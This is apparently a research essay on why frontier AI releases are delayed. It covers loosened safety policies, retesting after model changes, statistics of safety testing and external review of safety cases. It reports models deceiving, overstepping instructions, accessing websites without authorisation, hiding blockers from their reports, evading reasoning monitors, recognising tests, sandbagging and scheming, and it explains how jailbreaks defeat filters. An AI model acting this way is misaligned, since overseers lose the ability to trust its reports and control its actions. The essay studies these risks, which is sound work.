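A company can also get past a threshold by changing its rules. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it published its current framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, saying it hadn't used them in practice.

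OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm what the rival had done and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it removed a unilateral promise from version 3.0 of its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the original 2023 policy, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

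Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still commits to delaying if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe, in which case Anthropic must at least match them. Both commitments apply only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model that was dangerous only because it could help people make biological weapons would not trigger either, although Anthropic separately plans to maintain its existing protections against that danger.

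In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company's interests, because a company doesn't need a promise to do what it already wants to do. If the company can withdraw the promise before it has to pause, employees and governments can't plan around it.

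*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum that defended the change, replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

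The reply is right that the old promise was conditional, as readers of the policy could have known. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not provide at once, the company could use temporary measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level instead of stopping entirely. But the freedom to pause doesn't replace a commitment to pause, because any company can pause voluntarily, and the choice now belongs to the same executives who would otherwise approve the release.

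Smaller changes to a threshold's definition can matter too. Anthropic has revised its definition of automated AI research twice since February. In April it clarified that AI would have to double the rate at which AI systems improve, and that doubling the productivity of researchers would not be enough. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed it down so that the overall pace stayed the same.

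Suppose that more computing and better methods have been making AI development nine times as effective each year. Doubling that pace would mean fitting two years of progress into one, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Now suppose that without AI tools the factor would have fallen to three, and that the tools keep it at nine. The tools have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been without them, because 3 × 3 = 9, but progress is no faster than before. Under the July definition, the model has therefore not crossed the threshold. Anthropic chose this definition because it wants the threshold to detect an acceleration, and it admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, the choice of definition can determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards, even if the model and its test results stay the same.

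The people who approve releases also help change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the executives decide, and the board can reverse their decision.

There is no sign that either company's change allowed the release of a model that the old rules were holding back. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it believed that none of its models could yet pose a severe risk in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Anthropic described its change as preparation for a problem it had not yet faced. If these accounts are accurate, the changes may have prevented future delays, which release dates would not show.

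## Why finished safety work is reopened

A developer can also have to reopen finished safety work when no rule has changed. If a late test exposes a flaw, the repair may produce a new checkpoint, and staff then have to work out which of the old results still hold. Of the explanations for delays, this rework most resembles Cargill's rule.

### Why a result belongs to one version

In ordinary software, changing one file leaves the others as they were, so their old test results usually still count. In a language model, refusing dangerous requests and every other behaviour depend on the same billions of numbers, called weights, and further training adjusts many of them at once. Training that makes a model more persistent at coding could also make it less likely to stop when it should. Nobody can reliably inspect the weights and confirm that only the intended behaviour changed, so staff have to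 rerun the tests.

Changes outside the weights affect fewer results:

| What the developer changes | Tests of what the model can do | Tests of what it refuses by itself | Tests of the whole product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, through further training | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| A setting that makes the model refuse more | Keep, if refusals were off | Repeat | Repeat |
| A separate filter | Keep | Keep | Repeat |

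This is a simplification. A developer might argue that some results still hold after a small amount of training, but they would have to make that case and get someone else to accept it.

OpenAI has published separate results for different versions of the same model. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compared the updated model with the 15 August version. The tests covered resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, even though the update was about mental health. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in late September 2026 and updated them within about two weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a new system card dated 7 October, covered jailbreaks, false statements and alignment (whether a model behaves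 as its developers intend) for the updated models.

### Flaws found just before launch

Some tests can't start early. Nobody can attack a model's complete protections until the developer has assembled them, and staff can't check whether a model stays within its instructions on long tasks until it can do those tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a similar order. OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (closed-off test environments) during research, tests their alignment when its own staff start using them, and adds protections against large-scale misuse for the public release. A model that fails an alignment test may therefore be only weeks from launch.

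Outside testers also start late. METR received GPT-5 28 days before its release. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a group of biological-risk testers had 22 days, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

A flaw found late in testing can cause a delay much longer than the repair itself. Suppose a developer plans 30 days of testing, with ten days on what the model can do, ten on its alignment and ten on attacks against its safeguards. On day 28, an attacker gets past the safeguards, and staff spend three days retraining the model. Because retraining produces a new checkpoint, they repeat all 30 days of tests and finish on day 61, 31 days later than planned.

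If they could repair a separate filter instead, they would need to repeat only the attacks and would finish on day 41. They would also finish on day 41 if they had started with the attacks, because they would have found the flaw on day 8, with few other results to redo. Real tests overlap, which shortens all these delays, but the order of the tests and the kind of repair still matter.

Developers use regression tests to check that a new version hasn't lost something an earlier one had. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing and also launched new automated attacks. Rerunning known jailbreaks is quicker than finding them, but it can't reveal a weakness that only the new version has.

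### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had scored poorly on alignment tests, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions when pursuing a task. It also carried on without asking for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

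News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called it a delay. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the launch was cancelled.

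OpenAI's later releases support describing GPT-6.1 Astra as "cancelled". OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Terra, whose safety results appear in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October. But its next Astra model was GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, and there is no sign that GPT-6.1 Astra ever came out. For customers who wanted a better Astra model, the cancellation amounted to a delay of 17 to 47 days, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra or a separate model.

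The rework explanation holds only if OpenAI considered the safety work finished before it found these flaws, and nothing public shows that it did. The October date shows only that OpenAI expected to finish by then, and the company may have picked the date for commercial reasons. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, so an October launch would have kept up the pace. The tests may have found the flaws while the model's evaluation was still under way. In that case, OpenAI was making a threshold decision, and it decided against release.

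The nature of the flaw may explain why OpenAI gave up the launch instead of repairing the model in a few days. The Associated Press reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence was part of the model's appeal, since one of its main improvements was supposed to be working without human help. If the same training produced both the improvement and the flaw, a filter would not have separated them, and OpenAI would have had to retrain the model and repeat its tests, which is the slowest case in the 30-day example.

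The standard for passing may also have changed. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have passed in August. Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision but objected to a private company making it.

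### GPT-6.2 Astra

The clearest evidence of rework comes from the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, because SecureBio published the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio received access to the model | 22 |
| 30 October | SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings | 18 |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplied updated versions intended for launch | 11 |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivered its final report | 4 |
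| 17 November | OpenAI released the model | 0 |

The flaw was in how the model handled requests for help evading DNA screening, the checks DNA suppliers make to avoid filling dangerous orders. OpenAI has two protections against such requests. The model should refuse them, and separate classifiers should block them if it doesn't. With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused every request in SecureBio's test, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped, and SecureBio warned that a user might be able to apply the same help to a dangerous sequence. After the preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

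With the full safeguards on, every version that SecureBio tested blocked these requests from the start. The gap still mattered, because attackers may find a way past the classifiers and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers.

GPT-6 Astra's perfect refusal score was therefore a poor guide to its successor's, even though the two models were released about two months apart and scored similarly on the screening-evasion task with the biological safeguards removed (72.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 69.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra).

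Naming the checkpoint doesn't always identify which version the testers had, either. All of SecureBio's versions shared one underlying checkpoint, but their refusal rates ranged from zero to 100 per cent because their safeguards differed. Being able to change the safeguards without changing the checkpoint may also be why the repair took no more than a week. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company could make the model refuse more for users it considered high-risk, and it may have been able to adjust GPT-6.2 Astra in a similar way.

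These dates fit the rework explanation well. The flaw, the repair and the retest all came within the last 22 days, and the model launched with a revised safeguard. However, SecureBio had begun testing only four days before it reported the flaw, so the safety work was not yet complete. There is also no evidence that the repair postponed the launch. OpenAI may have allowed three weeks to leave time to fix whatever the testers found.

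OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, covers both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a companion model for everyday work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, went through the main findings. For Astra, they were:

| Change | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Improved | Ability at cybersecurity tasks; protection against distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers |
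| About the same as GPT-6 Astra | Most alignment tests, especially those involving long tasks with tools |
| Got worse | Reporting of known obstacles in its work; resistance to jailbreaks; tendency to recognise tests; ability to evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, in some tests |
| Adjusted | Which high-risk requests the model refuses, after the drop in jailbreak resistance |

The improvement in cybersecurity also makes the model more dangerous. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in that area and High in biology. It was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach High for AI self-improvement, so OpenAI increased its monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with admitting this but doubted that the extra measures would be enough when it mattered most. He also thought the adjustment to refusals had only partly made up for the lost jailbreak resistance.

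GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles, which is awkward because deception was one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. A model misleads the person relying on it if it knows that something has blocked its work and leaves this out of its report. OpenAI apparently regards this as a form of deception, since the system card has a section headed "Blocker Deception". GPT-6.2 Astra may have behaved much better than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but the card's main findings don't show whether it did, because they compare it with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released.

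Unchanged alignment scores may not be reassuring either. Mowshowitz expected tests to become more misleading over time while the demands on models rose, so he took similar scores as a sign that OpenAI was falling behind on alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater tendency to recognise tests is another reason to doubt such scores.

### Anthropic and Mythos

Anthropic's best-known delay of 2026 looks less like rework. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but considered it too good at finding security flaws for a general release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as having similar capabilities. Anthropic has said it held Mythos back for four months. At most ten weeks passed between the announcement and Fable's release, so the four months must have started before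 the announcement or ended after the release.

A rival explanation is that Mythos was too expensive to serve to the general public. If cost was the only obstacle, the wait should have ended when Anthropic had more computing power or a cheaper model, regardless of safeguards. But the public version came with strict protections in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic also made a version without them, called Mythos 5. This supports Anthropic's account but doesn't rule out cost, because both could have delayed the release. If the safeguards took three months and the computing power took four, the computing power alone would explain the fourth month.

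Even by Anthropic's own account, this was a threshold decision. The company found that the model had a dangerous ability, decided against a general release, and later released a model of similar ability with stronger protections. Nobody appears to have considered the safeguards finished and then found them broken.

### Anthropic's pauses in November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed three more delays on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026):

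- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. This pushed back some launches.
- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- It had put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve that model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

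Some press reports conflated these. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) attached the six weeks to a release, although the passage it quoted about releases gives no length of time. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) clearly applies the six weeks to pretraining. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) also described a training delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the pause in general releases, which was real but separate.

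The six weeks therefore can't be a gap between finished safety work and release, because the model didn't exist yet. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its progress by January was unsatisfactory. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the delay was a real pause, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be moving its computers to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

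In discussing the pause in releases, Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This suggests that the requirement rose with the models' abilities, so a classifier that was good enough for an earlier model could become inadequate without getting any worse. Pausing for that reason is a threshold decision. It would be rework if Anthropic had already approved the classifiers for these models and then found a flaw, but it is unclear from Amodei's statement whether it had.

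With the model that Anthropic restricted internally, testing was still going on, so the safety work was plainly unfinished.

Anthropic also plans to try a delay that applies even when no flaw has been found. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable. Lotz reported that Amodei presented this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The fixed wait resembles "relatively done" work, but it delays research rather than a public release.

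### The dates that developers leave out

Each of these judgements would be firmer if developers published the date when they considered the safety work finished, but they rarely do, and system cards seldom make it clear. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card on launch day, so its date doesn't show whether the last test ended in October or the night before launch. SecureBio's timeline is unusually detailed, but it covers only biological risks and leaves the last four days before launch unexplained.

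Planned launch dates are hard to find too, and outsiders can't measure a delay without one. OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Without that report, the public might have seen OpenAI go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra and never learned of the cancellation.

Known cases probably understate how often developers redo safety work, because repairs that fit within the planned testing time don't delay the release. They could also overstate how often safety is the reason for a delay. Companies choose which pauses to announce, and in autumn 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower AI development. A pause for safety supported that position in a way that a pause caused by a shortage of computing power would not have.

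OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra deserves more trust than Amodei's statement about the classifiers. OpenAI had to make the embarrassing admission that a model nearly ready for launch was unusually deceptive. Amodei also admitted a shortcoming, but he gave no model, start date or test result that an outsider could check.

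## Why the last evidence of safety costs the most

Even a developer who finds no flaws may need a long time to show that a model is safe. A filter that has blocked 100 dangerous requests in a row might still let through one in 1,000, and the direct way to find out is to run far more tests. The number of tests needed rises steeply with the standard of proof, but developers can calculate it in advance with a short formula.

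### Counting clean tests

Suppose that a filter fails on a share *p* of dangerous requests, and that each test is an independent, random draw from the requests it will face in use. The filter passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or worse with confidence *C*, the developer needs a clean run so long that a filter this bad would rarely manage it:

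(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

If the developer will accept at most one failure in 1,000, so that *p* = 0.001, the numbers are:

| Confidence | Tests if none fails | Total tests if exactly one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,302 | 3,889 |
| 95% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99% | 4,603 | 6,636 |
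| 99.9% | 6,905 | 9,230 |

Going from 90 to 99 per cent confidence takes 2,301 more clean tests, about as many as it took to reach 90 per cent. Reaching 99.9 per cent takes another 2,302. Each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, so the doubt never reaches zero.

Showing a lower failure rate requires even more tests than reaching higher confidence. At 90 per cent confidence, the developer needs 230 tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 100, 2,302 for one in 1,000, and 23,025 for one in 10,000.

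Whether this delays a release depends on how long each test takes. Automated tests can run in parallel, so thousands of them may take only hours. But if an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, ten experts working 40-hour weeks would spend about one week on 2,302 tests, two on 4,603 and nearly ten on 23,025.

### After a failure

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) also gives the figure of 4,603, in an example from a nuclear power station. The utility company wanted to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the reactor's shutdown software would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. It planned to run 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, slightly more than the formula requires.

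If a test failed, the company would have to fix the fault, even though statistically it could have left the software alone and continued to 6,636 tests. No regulator would license a reactor with a known fault in its safety software. The regulator proposed treating the repaired software as new and making it pass the whole series of tests from the beginning.

Littlewood and Wright showed that restarting the test count after a failure can be too lenient, because it ignores the failure. The rule looks strict only because it also gives the software no credit for the tests it passed earlier. They calculated how many further clean tests the software should have to pass, depending on when it first failed. Their method starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and requires 4,602 tests at the outset instead of 4,603.

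| First failure | Further clean tests required |
|---|---|
| 1st test | 6,634 |
| 1,000th test | 5,635 |
| 2,033rd test | 4,602 |
| 4,602nd test | 2,033 |

An early failure suggests poor software, so the next test should be harder than the first. Under this rule a late failure makes the next test easier, which Littlewood and Wright disliked for safety-critical systems. They preferred to set the target as a prediction, such as a 99 per cent chance of no failures in the next 46 demands. Meeting that target also takes 4,602 failure-free tests at first, but after a failure on the last one, it takes another 4,627.

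Restarting the same test after each failure also gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. Software that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has a 1 per cent chance of getting through 4,603 demands without a failure. If the company ran the whole test 69 times without improving the software, there would be an even chance of at least one pass.

None of these rules allows for a repair that makes things worse. Littlewood and Wright assumed that the failure rate stays the same after a fix, which is cautious if the fix works. They acknowledged, however, that a bad fix could do unlimited damage. An AI developer that repairs a flaw by further training may have to start testing again from zero.

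A newer rule deals with failures that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) assumes that developers can fix or plan for the kinds of failure they have already seen, so the rule limits the chance that the next session will produce a new kind.

Naturalists have a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will be a species they haven't recorded. The classic estimate is the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the number of animals caught. If 1,000 sessions with an AI agent have produced five kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about five in 1,000.

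A developer who recalculates such a figure after every session and stops as soon as it looks good has many chances to be fooled by luck. Li and colleagues' limit holds at every point in the testing at once, at the developer's chosen confidence level, so checking it repeatedly doesn't make it less reliable. On records of real sessions with coding agents, it was tighter than the limit from the classic method with a simple correction for repeated checking.

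### Where testing runs out

No feasible number of tests is enough for the rarest failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a tester would wait 1.14 million years to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

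They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement. For one experimental program, the extrapolation implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before it was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a one-in-ten-million annual chance of catastrophe, raises the same problem. To show by testing alone that a system meets that limit, even with 90 per cent confidence, a developer would have to simulate a full year of all use of the system about 23 million times without a catastrophe. A safety case with such a limit therefore has to rely mainly on arguments about why a catastrophe is unlikely. Engineers in other industries accept the same constraint. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508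 recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Extrapolation can still be useful at less extreme levels. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses small sets of test queries to predict how risks will grow when a model handles far more queries. The paper expresses the hope that, for many risks, past queries will resemble future ones.

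A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one is safe. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated that if a development method has succeeded all *n* times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight safe models in a row, the chance that the ninth is safe would be 90 per cent. Even this assumes that the new model is like the old ones, but GPT-6.2 Astra at first refused far fewer requests for help evading DNA screening than GPT-6 Astra had.

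Littlewood and Strigini also found that debugging brings diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units, less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the system less.

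### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work of building a reliable system a "march of nines", and he thinks each added nine takes the same amount of work. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the self-driving team he led at Tesla had got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years. After a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, he had thought the technology was very close. He now finds demonstrations unimpressive, because a system that works 90 per cent of the time has only reached the first nine.

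Each added nine of reliability takes about ten times as many tests to demonstrate. At 90 per cent confidence, demonstrating 99.9 per cent reliability takes 2,302 tests without a failure, and demonstrating 99.999 per cent takes 230,258. If each test costs the same and each nine is no harder to engineer than the last, testing will eventually cost more than engineering.

Current AI models are still some way from this kind of reliability, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four similar questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row, averaged 86 per cent.

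Small differences between models on single tries became large on the stricter score. Claude Opus 5.5's gap behind GPT-6.2 Astra grew from 6.6 to 29.4 percentage points.

These were not safety tests. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use. But the chance of a perfect record falls with each additional attempt, whether a filter has to stop every dangerous request or a model has to get 16 answers right.

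### Where the formula breaks

*Humanity's First Exam* also shows why 1,000 test runs may provide less evidence than 1,000 independent tests. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered the same question correctly four times in a row 91.5 per cent of the time, but it did so 97.5 per cent of the time. It usually got a question right every time or wrong every time, so repeating the question revealed very little. Changing some details of the question was much closer to running a new test.

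Suppose a developer runs each of 100 prompts 46 times and sees no failures in 4,600 runs. If the model always treats a given prompt the same way, those runs amount to only 100 tests. The developer can then rule out, with 99 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 4.5 per cent, whereas 4,600 independent tests would have ruled out rates above 0.1 per cent.

Repeating each prompt is still worthwhile for less consistent models. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), estimated failure rates were near zero after a few samples of each prompt, then rose with further sampling and settled only after a moderate number of repeats.

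The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports that a system using language models to turn written descriptions into engineering models succeeded in all 604 test cases. The paper puts the failure rate below about 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for the mix of cases and models tested.

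The nuclear utility could describe real use fairly well because it had a list of accident types and estimates of their likelihood. Developers of general-purpose AI have no such list. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, and that what a model can do depends on the prompts and tools people use with it.

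Attackers make the problem worse because they search for failures. If a filter fails on one dangerous request in 1,000, the same formula gives an attacker who sends 2,302 independent requests a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and one may be enough. Monitoring can help by cutting off the attacker's account before it has sent that many.

Attackers also learn from their attempts and share what works. Someone with a reliable jailbreak may get through nearly every time, even if the filter stops 99.9 per cent of all dangerous requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that jailbreaks can make rare catastrophic failures much more common, and that large-scale use can make unlikely events almost certain to happen eventually. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of requests (*Evaluating LLM Safety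 Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026), so a filter that misses one in 1,000 dangerous requests and receives 50,000 a day lets about 50 through daily.

What an AI agent keeps after a failed attempt also matters. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a dangerous task with four stages. Evaluators test an agent ten times at each stage, and it fails all 40 tests. They want to be 97.5 per cent confident that its chance of completing the whole task is at most one in 100.

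If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must succeed four times in a row, so the record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one stage. If the agent keeps its progress, it can work through the stages one at a time, and the same record supports the claim for only ten attempts.

Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than it was in the tests, which the tests can't establish. A model that recognised a test and deliberately did badly would break this assumption. Safeguard tests have the opposite weakness, because a model might refuse more often when it suspects it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater tendency to recognise tests makes this a practical concern. A model that behaves differently in tests could pass a million of them and still fail often in use, and more tests of the same kind would not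 help.

### A long tail without a misjudged schedule

The test counts for a failure rate of one in 1,000 resemble Cargill's joke. The first 90 per cent of confidence takes 2,302 tests, and the next nine percentage points take another 2,301. The second half of the project surprised Cargill's programmers, but a developer who wants 99 per cent confidence can plan for all 4,603 tests before training begins.

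The developer can't know in advance whether a failure will interrupt the run. A filter that fails once in 10,000 requests is ten times better than the standard requires, yet it has a 37 per cent chance of failing at least once in 4,603 tests. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing them all, it would have to fail only about once in 90,000 requests. A schedule with time for exactly 4,603 tests would therefore repeat the mistake in Cargill's joke, because it would leave no time to deal with a failure.

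A long final stretch of testing can delay a release only if the developer requires failures to be very rare. OpenAI published no such requirement for GPT-6 Astra's refusals, and a few hundred varied tests can measure a failure rate as high as that model's 8.5 per cent reasonably well. When OpenAI and Anthropic explained their delays in 2026, neither said it was waiting for more failure-free tests.

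## How long outside evaluation takes

A finished safety case is most likely to wait when someone outside the company, such as an evaluator at METR or the UK AI Security Institute, still has work to do on it. Evaluators have usually taken between three days and three weeks to test a model. Reviewing the developer's argument that the model is safe can take months, and most published reviews came out after the model was released.

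### Testing a model and reviewing an argument

A tester gets access to one or more versions of the model, sets them tasks and reports what they could do. For GPT-5, METR also used AI to go through the model's written reasoning, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). This helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading.

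A reviewer starts from the developer's written argument and looks for steps that don't follow. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is built on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could happen. More testing would help settle the claim about covert abilities but would do little to settle the other.

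Reviewers can find mistakes that testers would miss. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

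METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because, since the model's release, nobody had publicly reported it automating a key field of research. A review before the release could not have used the absence of such reports as evidence.

### Four person-months on one safety case

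The most detailed account of how much work a review takes comes from Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had published a safety case about "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way:

1. To do so, a model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in) and the stealth of a top human.
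2. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on this safety case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They first read it separately and noted their concerns. Then they worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, looked for counterexamples and weighed the evidence. They also wrote three "counter-cases", arguments that the safety case did not justify deployment.

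They were looking for defeaters, specific doubts that would undermine a step in the argument if they were true. These were among the main problems they found:

- Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. The reviewers had to choose their own definition, which was a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.
- The safety case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant one laboratory or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
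- People have caused enormous damage without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.
- The test results gave only weak support to the claim that the model would lack these abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately doing badly.
- Google DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself, but it neither estimated the risk that remained nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

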